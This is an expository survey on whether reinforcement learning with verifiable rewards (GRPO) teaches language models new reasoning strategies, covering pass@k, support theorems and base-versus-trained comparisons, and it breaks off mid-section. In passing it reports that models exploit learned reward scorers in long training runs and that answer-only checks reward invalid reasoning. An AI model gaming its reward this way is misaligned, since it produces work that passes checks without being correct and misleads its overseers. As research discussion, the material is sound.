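# Whether reinforcement learning leads language models to new reasoning strategies, and whether the resulting reasoning is valid

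## How models are trained by reward, and what counts as a new strategy or a valid output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Reasoning models, which write out their working, or trace, before giving an answer, then go through a further stage. Developers have them attempt problems many times and reinforce the attempts whose final answer passes a check.

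Reinforcement learning raises language models' scores a great deal, and researchers disagree about why. Some think reward leads a model to methods that its earlier training never supplied, while others think it only makes the model more reliable at picking methods it already had. The validity of the reasoning is also a concern, because a model can reach the right answer through a step that makes no sense, and checking the answer cannot catch that. Both issues depend on how the training works and on how "new" and "valid" are defined.

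### Imitation, filtering and reward

The simplest way to change a model after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The model learns to copy whatever is in those solutions, including their faults. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that did most to start the current debate, argues that people who write up solutions tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts, so a model that imitates them gets no practice in either.

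Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own solutions. The developer samples several attempts at each problem, discards those with wrong answers and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, compared two versions of this method. One drew all its attempts from the starting model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed during training. The two performed similarly early on, but the version with fresh attempts later did clearly better. Because both versions discard wrong attempts, neither trains the model to avoid them.

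In distillation, the solutions used for training come from a stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, built a set of roughly 800,000 examples for its own pipeline. DeepSeek produced most of the reasoning examples by sampling from a partly trained version of R1 and keeping the best outputs. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same data. A student model can learn methods from its teacher that it would never have produced alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this difference from reinforcement learning. It matters for interpreting the evidence because a gain from distillation shows that a model can learn a new method from another model, which is a much weaker result than finding one itself.

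*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, reinforcement learning for chatbots mostly relied on a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score each output. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced that network with a function that checks the output. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, writes that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. The program may compare the final answer with a reference answer or run the model's code against tests. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also includes format constraints among the checks.

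In mathematics, the reward usually depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it, though a little may be added for format. This also limits which problems a model can practise on. The mathematical part of DeepSeek's training data contained 26,000 questions, each ending in a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily tell whether a proof was correct.

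The fixed checker used in RLVR has no learned weaknesses for a model to exploit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it can fail only if a model finds outputs that pass the check without being correct. This exception is large, because a trace that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning always passes.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, July 2026) still called it the workhorse of the field. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt would earn. GRPO drops this network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another.

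A training step begins with a problem, at which the model makes a group of G attempts. (DeepSeek used groups of 16.) The checker gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The advantage A_i therefore measures how far an attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make every token of an attempt more probable in its context if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. It also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. At least in DeepSeek's case, this penalty allows more drift than it might seem to, because the company replaced the reference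 copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

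Mroueh gives the general formula for the advantage GRPO assigns under right-or-wrong rewards. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has one of −√(p/(1−p)). Rarer successes therefore get a larger advantage, about +2.65 when one attempt in eight is correct. So GRPO favours an unusual attempt that works, but only if the model produces one during training.

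If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each reward minus the mean is therefore 0, and the group does not move the model. (The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight attempts succeed. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent and show that they occur with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the number of attempts in the group. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, based on the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. For a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts, the formula gives 92%.

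One popular remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same result. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results, and reports that this reaches the same performance sooner. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this does not help with hard problems, which, with a fixed group size, most often yield no signal and are discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of attempts from problem to problem. However the attempts are allocated, the model learns from a problem only after solving it at least once.

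The algorithm also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct attempt gets +1.73, just like the step that solved the problem. Shao and colleagues tried a variant in which a separate network scored each step, and it did better than scoring only finished outputs. DeepSeek nonetheless kept learned scorers out of R1's reasoning training because it found that models exploit them in long runs.

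### Where the question came from

Programs such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found moves that no human had taught them. Yue and colleagues trace the widespread belief that RLVR can also lead language models to new strategies to such successes in Go and Atari video games. The analogy is imperfect because a Go program that plays itself always has something to learn from, since one side wins however badly both play. When a language model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts earn the same reward, and it learns nothing from them.

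The belief took hold in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper's most striking model was the experimental DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning in between. In this literature, a base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. The reward depended on the answer and the format. The prompt asked only that the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags, then its answer between another. Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, and wanted to see what it would do without them.

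The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake" and "verify", and found that they were five to seven times as frequent at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and rechecked its work, though this training had included no examples of doing so.

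The model may not have discovered this behaviour through the training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages held answers that OpenAI's models had written. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Sceptics who doubt that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies would give a similar explanation.

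The surge in "wait" may also be partly due to a higher length limit. At step 8,200, about when the surge began, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and the paper credits this change with a jump in both score and length. Counting the word also doesn't show whether the model adopted a new strategy. A strategy here is the method used to solve a problem, not the wording of the solution, and a model can write "wait" and then continue with the same method.

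A year earlier, Shao and colleagues had found contrary evidence. With GRPO, the answer their model gave most often over many attempts was correct more often, but the share of problems it could solve at least once did not improve. They concluded that the training was promoting correct answers already among the model's likely outputs. Yue and colleagues later reported that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. All such claims rest on a measure called pass@k.

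### Measuring what a model can solve

A model's pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure gives some indication of coverage, the set of problems a model can solve within k attempts. Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, and Yue and colleagues extended it to any task with an automatic check.

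One could estimate pass@k for a problem by making k attempts and seeing whether any succeeds, but that wastes information and gives a noisy result. The usual procedure is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no correct attempt. Their ratio is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all incorrect. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two correct, there are 70 possible selections for k = 4, and 15 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Plugging the observed success rate of 25% into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1−p)^k, would give 68%, and this method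 underestimates on average.

When the chance of success per attempt, p, is known, however, the formula 1 − (1−p)^k gives pass@k exactly. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
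| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

The column for 16 attempts also gives the chance that a GRPO group of DeepSeek's size contains at least one success. In the column for 256, a model that solves a problem nearly every time scores almost the same as one that solves it once in a hundred tries, so pass@k can mislead people who read it as a score of ability. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k at large k because it ignores reliability. They wanted to measure the limit of what a model can do, not its everyday performance.

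Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. DeepSeek's training data included science questions with four to eight options, and blind guessing among four options achieves a pass@16 of 99%. Competition problems with numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model that has narrowed an answer down to a few dozen candidates will soon guess it. Code that must pass a good set of tests is much harder to get right by luck.

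### Three senses of "new"

People who argue over whether RLVR finds new strategies often mean different things by the word.

On the strictest definition, a strategy is new only if it was absent from the base model. Almost no strategy literally meets this definition, because a language model gives every token, and hence every possible solution, some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. A solution can be literally absent when experimenters use a sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens, as they often do, but its absence then depends on the setting as much as on the model. For the definition to be useful, "absent" has to mean something like "no more probable than it would be if tokens were drawn at random".

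A looser reading counts a strategy as new if it was too rare to sample in practice, which depends on the training budget. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. But the run passed over its problem set only 1.6 times, so a typical problem got just 16 or 32 attempts. A method that the base model would use on a given problem once in a million attempts was effectively unavailable for that problem. It could still become common if training on easier problems made it more probable and the model carried it over to the harder one. Under the strict reading, the method would not be new because the base model could already produce it, but this distinction matters little to someone who just needs the problem solved.

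In the remaining sense, a new strategy is a new combination of known parts. A model may know how to factor a difference of squares and how to list a number's divisors without ever having used the first to set up the second. Most human originality in mathematics is arguably of this kind. Such combinations also tend to be rare, because the probabilities multiply. If a model makes each of four moves independently one time in a hundred, it makes all four together once in a hundred million attempts. Combinations also raise a separate question, which is whether practice on the parts lets the model assemble them. To answer it, an experimenter has to know which parts and which combinations the model had already been trained on. Hardly anyone can know this for a model pretrained on the open web, and DeepSeek could not fully account for the training data of its own base model.

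### Levels of validity

An output can be in good order at several levels, and passing at one says little about the next.

An output is well formed if it has the required format, such as reasoning between the correct tags, an answer where the checker reads it, or a program that compiles. Text between the correct tags can be nonsense and still be well formed. DeepSeek's format reward depended only on whether the output was well formed.

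A reasoning step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers judge traces, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that researchers use terms inconsistently. Some require the earlier steps to entail the new one, while others require only that nothing contradicts it. The survey treats agreement with the facts of the question as a separate criterion, groundedness. Judging whether a chain of reasoning derives its answer requires both criteria, because a correct inference from a misread number leads to the wrong result.

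A solution that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s reaches the correct answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. Digits are not factors, and the same step turns 12/24 into 1/4 when it equals 1/2. A reward based only on the final answer still gives the 16/64 solution full credit. If that solution is one of two successes in a group of eight attempts, GRPO gives each of its tokens an advantage of +1.73. An attempt in the same group that correctly divides the numerator and denominator by 16 but miscopies the result gets −0.58 on every token, including those for the correct division.

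Training will tend to suppress the strike-out rule on a varied set of fractions, because the rule nearly always fails there. This protection comes from the variety of the problems, not from the check, so a shortcut that works on most of the training set will survive and may well spread. Invalid reasoning also leads to right answers on much harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with the errors marked, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

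A trace is valid if every step is valid and the steps together derive the answer. The second condition rules out a trace that states several true facts about 16 and 64 and then gives 1/4 without deriving it from them. Long traces are harder to grade because they contain false starts. If a model makes an error and later retracts it, the trace fails a strict reading of the definition, even though the remaining argument may be perfect. Graders have to decide how to treat the abandoned steps, and two graders who decide differently will report different validity rates for the same model.

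Validity is easy to confuse with legibility, or whether a reader can follow the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, which made it harder to read but didn't affect whether the steps followed. If a trace skips an intermediate result, the next line can still follow from what came earlier, but the reader has to work out the missing step. A legible step can also be invalid, as in the example of striking out the sixes.

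Even a valid trace may not have caused the answer. A model may get the answer directly from the question, by recall or by a guess, and write out a valid derivation that played no part in it. Researchers often discuss this as a question of faithfulness, but Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the word has two uses. Some researchers mean that the text is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, while others mean that it accurately represents the process inside the model that led to the answer. A grader can judge consistency by reading the trace, but can't tell from reading alone whether the model used the trace to reach its answer.

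## What theory says this training can reach

GRPO learns nothing from a problem until one of the model's attempts succeeds. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) formalized this limitation as a theorem about what RLVR can never discover.

### The support theorem

A model's support on a problem is the set of correct outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. An output here is a complete sequence of tokens, working included. If q is the base model, π the trained model and x the problem, the theorem states that

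$$\text{supp}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \subseteq \text{supp}(q(\cdot \mid x))$$

Training can therefore remove correct outputs from the support but never add one. The theorem assumes that every update uses only attempts sampled from the current model. The proof starts from the base model, so the trained and base models have the same support at first. An output with zero probability is never sampled and contributes nothing to the update, so Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability stays at zero. The trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's on any problem as k grows without limit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same barrier from equations for how the success rate on a single problem changes during training, in which a rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

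This theorem doesn't rule out any solution for a language model, because the model already gives every possible solution some probability. Even if a sampling setting cuts off unlikely tokens, a training update can raise their probability above the cut-off. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice.

They therefore restate the claim for finite sampling, asking whether training can raise a correct output's probability from below a small threshold, such as one in ten thousand, to above it. Almost no full solution would meet such a threshold on its own. If a model gave each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, that exact solution would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model might still solve the problem every time, because a vast number of differently worded solutions also work. A useful threshold has to apply to the total probability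 of all correct outputs, or of all outputs that use a particular strategy. A later version of the paper applies it to the total probability of solving each problem. It calculates that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.037%.

For outputs below a threshold τ, the restated theorem limits the probability after an update to

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,e^{\beta}\,(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta})$$

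Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration mixed into the update, β is how strongly the reward affects the update, and δ is a limit on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. Wu and colleagues argue that rare outputs stay negligible when all three are small. But the square root makes this a weak bound. A δ of only 0.005 makes the last term 0.1, so the formula cannot rule out a rare output reaching 10%. A large improvement can also come from a small divergence per token. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 requires a KL divergence of about 3.9, which is less than 0.001 per token for a 5,000-token trace. Some training systems, including DAPO, omit the KL penalty.

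Wu and colleagues also show that ideal training on a single problem, with unlimited sampling, would multiply the probability of every correct output by the same factor. In the July 2025 version, they argued that such training tends to sacrifice coverage at large k. In the later version, they prove that pass@k never falls under such training, because the factor is never less than one. If trained models solve fewer problems than their base models at large k, as both this paper and Yue and colleagues report, the cause must be something absent from the ideal case, such as limited sampling or interference between problems.

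### One success in ten thousand attempts

Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%. The other 99.92% of the time, all eight fail and those attempts do not change the model. The problem would have to come up 1,250 times on average to yield one success, and about 3,700 times for a 95% chance of one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run went through its problem set less than twice.

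The prospects are better with 10,000 such problems. One pass over them takes 80,000 attempts and yields about eight successes, most likely on eight different problems. Those successes might be enough for the model to start improving on all the problems if they have steps in common. If the model had to learn each problem separately, it would be no closer to solving the other 9,992.

### Success on easy problems can carry over

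The support argument is about one problem at a time, and its proof assumes that updates from other samples do not affect an unsampled output. That would be true of a lookup table with a separate entry for every output, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update that makes a useful step more likely on an easy problem can also make it more likely on a hard problem that the model has never solved.

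*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that the presence of easy problems in training can decide whether training works at all. The model receives the links of two separate chains of n points, in any order, and a starting point. It has to name the last point on the starting point's chain, and the reward depends only on that answer. Problems are easy when they start near the end of a chain. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end, the model learns to follow the chain link by link, in a time that grows with the square of n. The method then works from any starting point. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time becomes exponential in n. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network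 that already has a slight preference for moving forward along a chain.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on systems of complexity 15. Training only on that complexity gave an accuracy of 52.9%, while an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%, though it contained nothing as hard as the test. This is good evidence that learning carries over from easier problems, but it doesn't show that easier problems can help a model that never solves the hard ones, since the model trained only on hard problems solved more than half of them.

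Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied what happens between the easy and hard extremes. Their simplified model can already perform each operation and has to learn to apply a list of them in the right order. With an answer-only reward it can learn short lists, but beyond a critical length the gradient (the signal for how to adjust the parameters) is exponentially small at the start of training. Mixing lengths avoids this problem, because progress on one length makes the next one learnable while the shorter lists still provide a signal. The model improves steadily if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but with large gaps it stalls for a long time and then improves abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, though some runs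 with widely spaced lengths never got past the stall.

The proof assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never gives the right answer, so a reward is reliable evidence that the model took the right steps. In real problems, a reward is often not reliable evidence of this.

### When reward favours the right step

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, allow wrong steps to earn reward. Their model solves a problem in S steps and at each step picks one of a fixed set of skills. Training cannot alter the skills, only how often the model picks each of them at each step. For any skill at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

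$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model picks this skill})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model picks another})}$$

On average, training raises the model's preference for the skill if ρ is above 1 and lowers it if ρ is below 1. The step's validity matters only through its effect on the chance of a correct answer.

Suppose that at every step the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and both remain true as the model improves. Training then finds the right sequence in a number of updates that grows in proportion to (1 + 1/α) and roughly to S², so a chain twice as long takes about four times as many updates. When the initial chance of picking the right skill is small, making it ten times smaller multiplies the number of updates by about a hundred.

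This count leaves out failed attempts, because the procedure samples each problem until an attempt succeeds and updates only on that attempt. A model might pick the right skill half the time, on a problem where each wrong pick halves the chance of a correct answer. The right skill then has a clear advantage at every step (α is 1), however long the chain, so the model would learn the right steps from its successes. But its initial success rate is only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, on a chain of 20 steps and about one in 100,000 on a chain of 40.

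In parity problems, a model often gets the right answer but learns almost nothing from it. The problem gives a string of d bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of an unknown subset of them. The model goes through the string and includes or skips each bit. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one bit affects the reward only if all the other choices are correct too. Barzilai and colleagues show that for a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits, so training would take exponentially long. They think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a correct answer.

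A poor base model can also make training settle on the wrong method. In another of their examples, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes 1 or 2 at each of two steps. The checker always accepts two 1s, but it accepts two 2s only when the input was 1. Let p be the model's initial chance of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds by writing 1 again, with probability p. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds only by writing 2 again on an input of 1, with probability (1−p)/2. Writing 1 first is more likely to succeed only when p is above one third, and training then leads to perfect accuracy. When p is below one third, the model ends up always writing 2 and is right half the time. A model with p = 0.3 initially writes two 1s in 9% of its attempts, but training still eliminates this perfect method.

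### Coverage and the cost of search

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound on how many outputs an algorithm must sample to find rare solutions. The bound depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model's probability for any output exceeds the base model's. This is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs to produce a good output by chance. In the worst case, an algorithm must sample about that many outputs, up to a ceiling set by the drift penalty, unless it checks at least an eighth of all possible outputs. The bound also applies to algorithms that deliberately seek out unusual outputs, which can greatly reduce the number of outputs that need checking but not the number they must sample.

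The proof uses a single prompt with one good output among many others. The result therefore describes how much search is needed when the model has no easier problem to learn from, which makes it compatible with Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm can search much less by exploring one step at a time. If a solution has four steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each right, the coefficient that governs the amount of search falls from 10,000 to 10. GRPO samples whole attempts, so it doesn't get this reduction.

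Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proved that a related measure of coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and keeps the best one. For GRPO, they report only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary. The example with p = 0.3 suggests that coverage isn't sufficient for GRPO. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph problem and found that coverage could get worse even as the models' predictions improved on average. A base model that predicts text better is therefore not always a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

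### Rewarding answers or steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from answer-only rewards need not take far more data than learning from rewards for individual steps. Their method takes a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total reward, and estimates step rewards that add up to those totals. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the estimates. The extra error grows with the number of steps to the power of 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. With coverage held fixed, chains ten times as long need at most about 1,000 times as much data for the same error, a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would produce.

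The coverage condition is hard to satisfy for language models. The data must include every combination of situation and action that a good policy would encounter, though not every full sequence. In a board game, this greatly reduces the data needed, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. But a language model's situation is the entire text so far, so covering the last step of a trace means covering the whole trace, unless different texts can be treated as equivalent.

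Even with enough data, GRPO may not use it well, since it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning on the intermediate steps can learn lists beyond the critical length, where answer-only reward provides almost no gradient. The step rewards in Jia and colleagues' method only need to add up to the right total and don't measure validity, so an invalid step that often leads to the right answer can earn a high reward.

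### Predictions for experiments

A curriculum should matter most when a model almost never solves the hard problems and the easier ones use the same steps. Unrelated easy problems should help little. Removing problems of medium difficulty should stall learning for a long time, even if many easy ones remain. When a model already solves the hard problems in most groups, putting easier ones first should make little difference. Most training sets mix difficulties, so a run may have an implicit curriculum even if nobody planned one.

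A longer run should help a model that is stuck between two levels of difficulty, and the improvement may come suddenly, but a longer run should do little for an isolated problem with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success. Early training can also favour the wrong method. In a toy simulation from *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first strengthens a common action that earns some reward and neglects a rare one that earns more. In Barzilai and colleagues' two-step example, a model that starts below one third never recovers, however long it trains. All these cases can produce a flat reward curve, so a plateau is poor evidence that a model has reached its limit.

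A better starting model should help if it solves more of the training problems when given many attempts, regardless of its average prediction error. The benefit may also appear abruptly once the model passes a threshold, like the one-third in the two-step example. Two teams could run the same algorithm on the same problems, one with a base model just above the threshold and the other with one just below it, and reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine its skills.

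## Repeated-sampling comparisons of trained models and their base models

The most direct way to test whether training lets a model solve problems its base model can't is to sample hundreds of attempts at the same problems from both models and compare how many problems each solves at least once. Shao and colleagues had done this for one model on two benchmarks. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues extended the comparison to many models, algorithms and kinds of task, and most later work on the question responds to their results.

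### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested models that other teams had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from the open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main set of models were trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and none for format. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. Trained and base models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on the larger test sets and 1,024 on the smallest ones, such as AIME 2024.

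With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. The base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, typically into the tens or hundreds, and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a set of 272 problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high AIME scores. These models were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts.

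The pattern was similar in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In the part of a programming benchmark that they list, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

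Distillation had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This result is a useful control because it shows that repeated sampling can detect wider coverage when it occurs.

### Coverage during training

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. The table gives their GRPO results as percentages.

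| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy and reduced coverage by less than a point. Between steps 150 and 450, however, the model gained only 3.2 points of accuracy on the test problems and lost 4.4 points of coverage. Coverage fell even on the training problems.

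Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including GRPO, DAPO and the older PPO. On the test problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling and conclude that all six algorithms are far from optimal. This standard is harsh, because to meet it a model must solve unfamiliar problems on the first try if its base model can solve them once in 256 tries, perhaps by luck.

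The same comparison also weakens the claim that base models always overtake trained models given enough samples. Three of the six algorithms produced models that exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did so on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The margins were at most 1.2 points. GRPO's figures come from its 150-step checkpoint, so the fairest reading is that coverage hardly changes at first and falls if training continues.

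Some of the fall may come from the trained model's outputs being less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also improved coverage a little. A KL penalty on drift left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

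### Guesses, cancelling errors and perplexity

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly within 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that produces many different answers will sometimes produce the right one by chance.

Yue and colleagues took several precautions against this. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer the 30 AIME 2024 problems without any working and removed those it occasionally got right. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18. The programming results are stronger evidence because they depend little on luck.

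They also read traces by hand. Among the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks support the view that base models can reason validly on problems they rarely solve. But both samples are small, and GSM8K is much easier than the benchmarks in dispute, so the checks can't establish which model has wider coverage of valid solutions.

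Hand checking can also go wrong. Yue and colleagues print two base-model traces as examples of correct reasoning on the hardest AIME 2024 problems. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73. The formula is right, but the trace is invalid under any definition that requires every step to follow.

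Yue and colleagues go further than coverage and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If a response has T tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, each in the context of the problem and the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

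They sampled 16 responses from the trained model and 16 from the base model, and measured the base model's perplexity on both. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own responses. But they did this for only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a response can have low perplexity even if it contains a crucial step that the base model was unlikely to produce. One token with a probability of one in 10,000 makes a 1,000-token response 10,000 times less likely than if that token were certain, but raises its perplexity by less than 1%.

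### Counting only valid solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the curves cross because pass@k counts correct answers that base models reach through flawed reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and its chain of thought is accurate and complete. If a model answers a problem correctly in 12 of 1,024 attempts, always through faulty reasoning, its pass@1,024 on that problem is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

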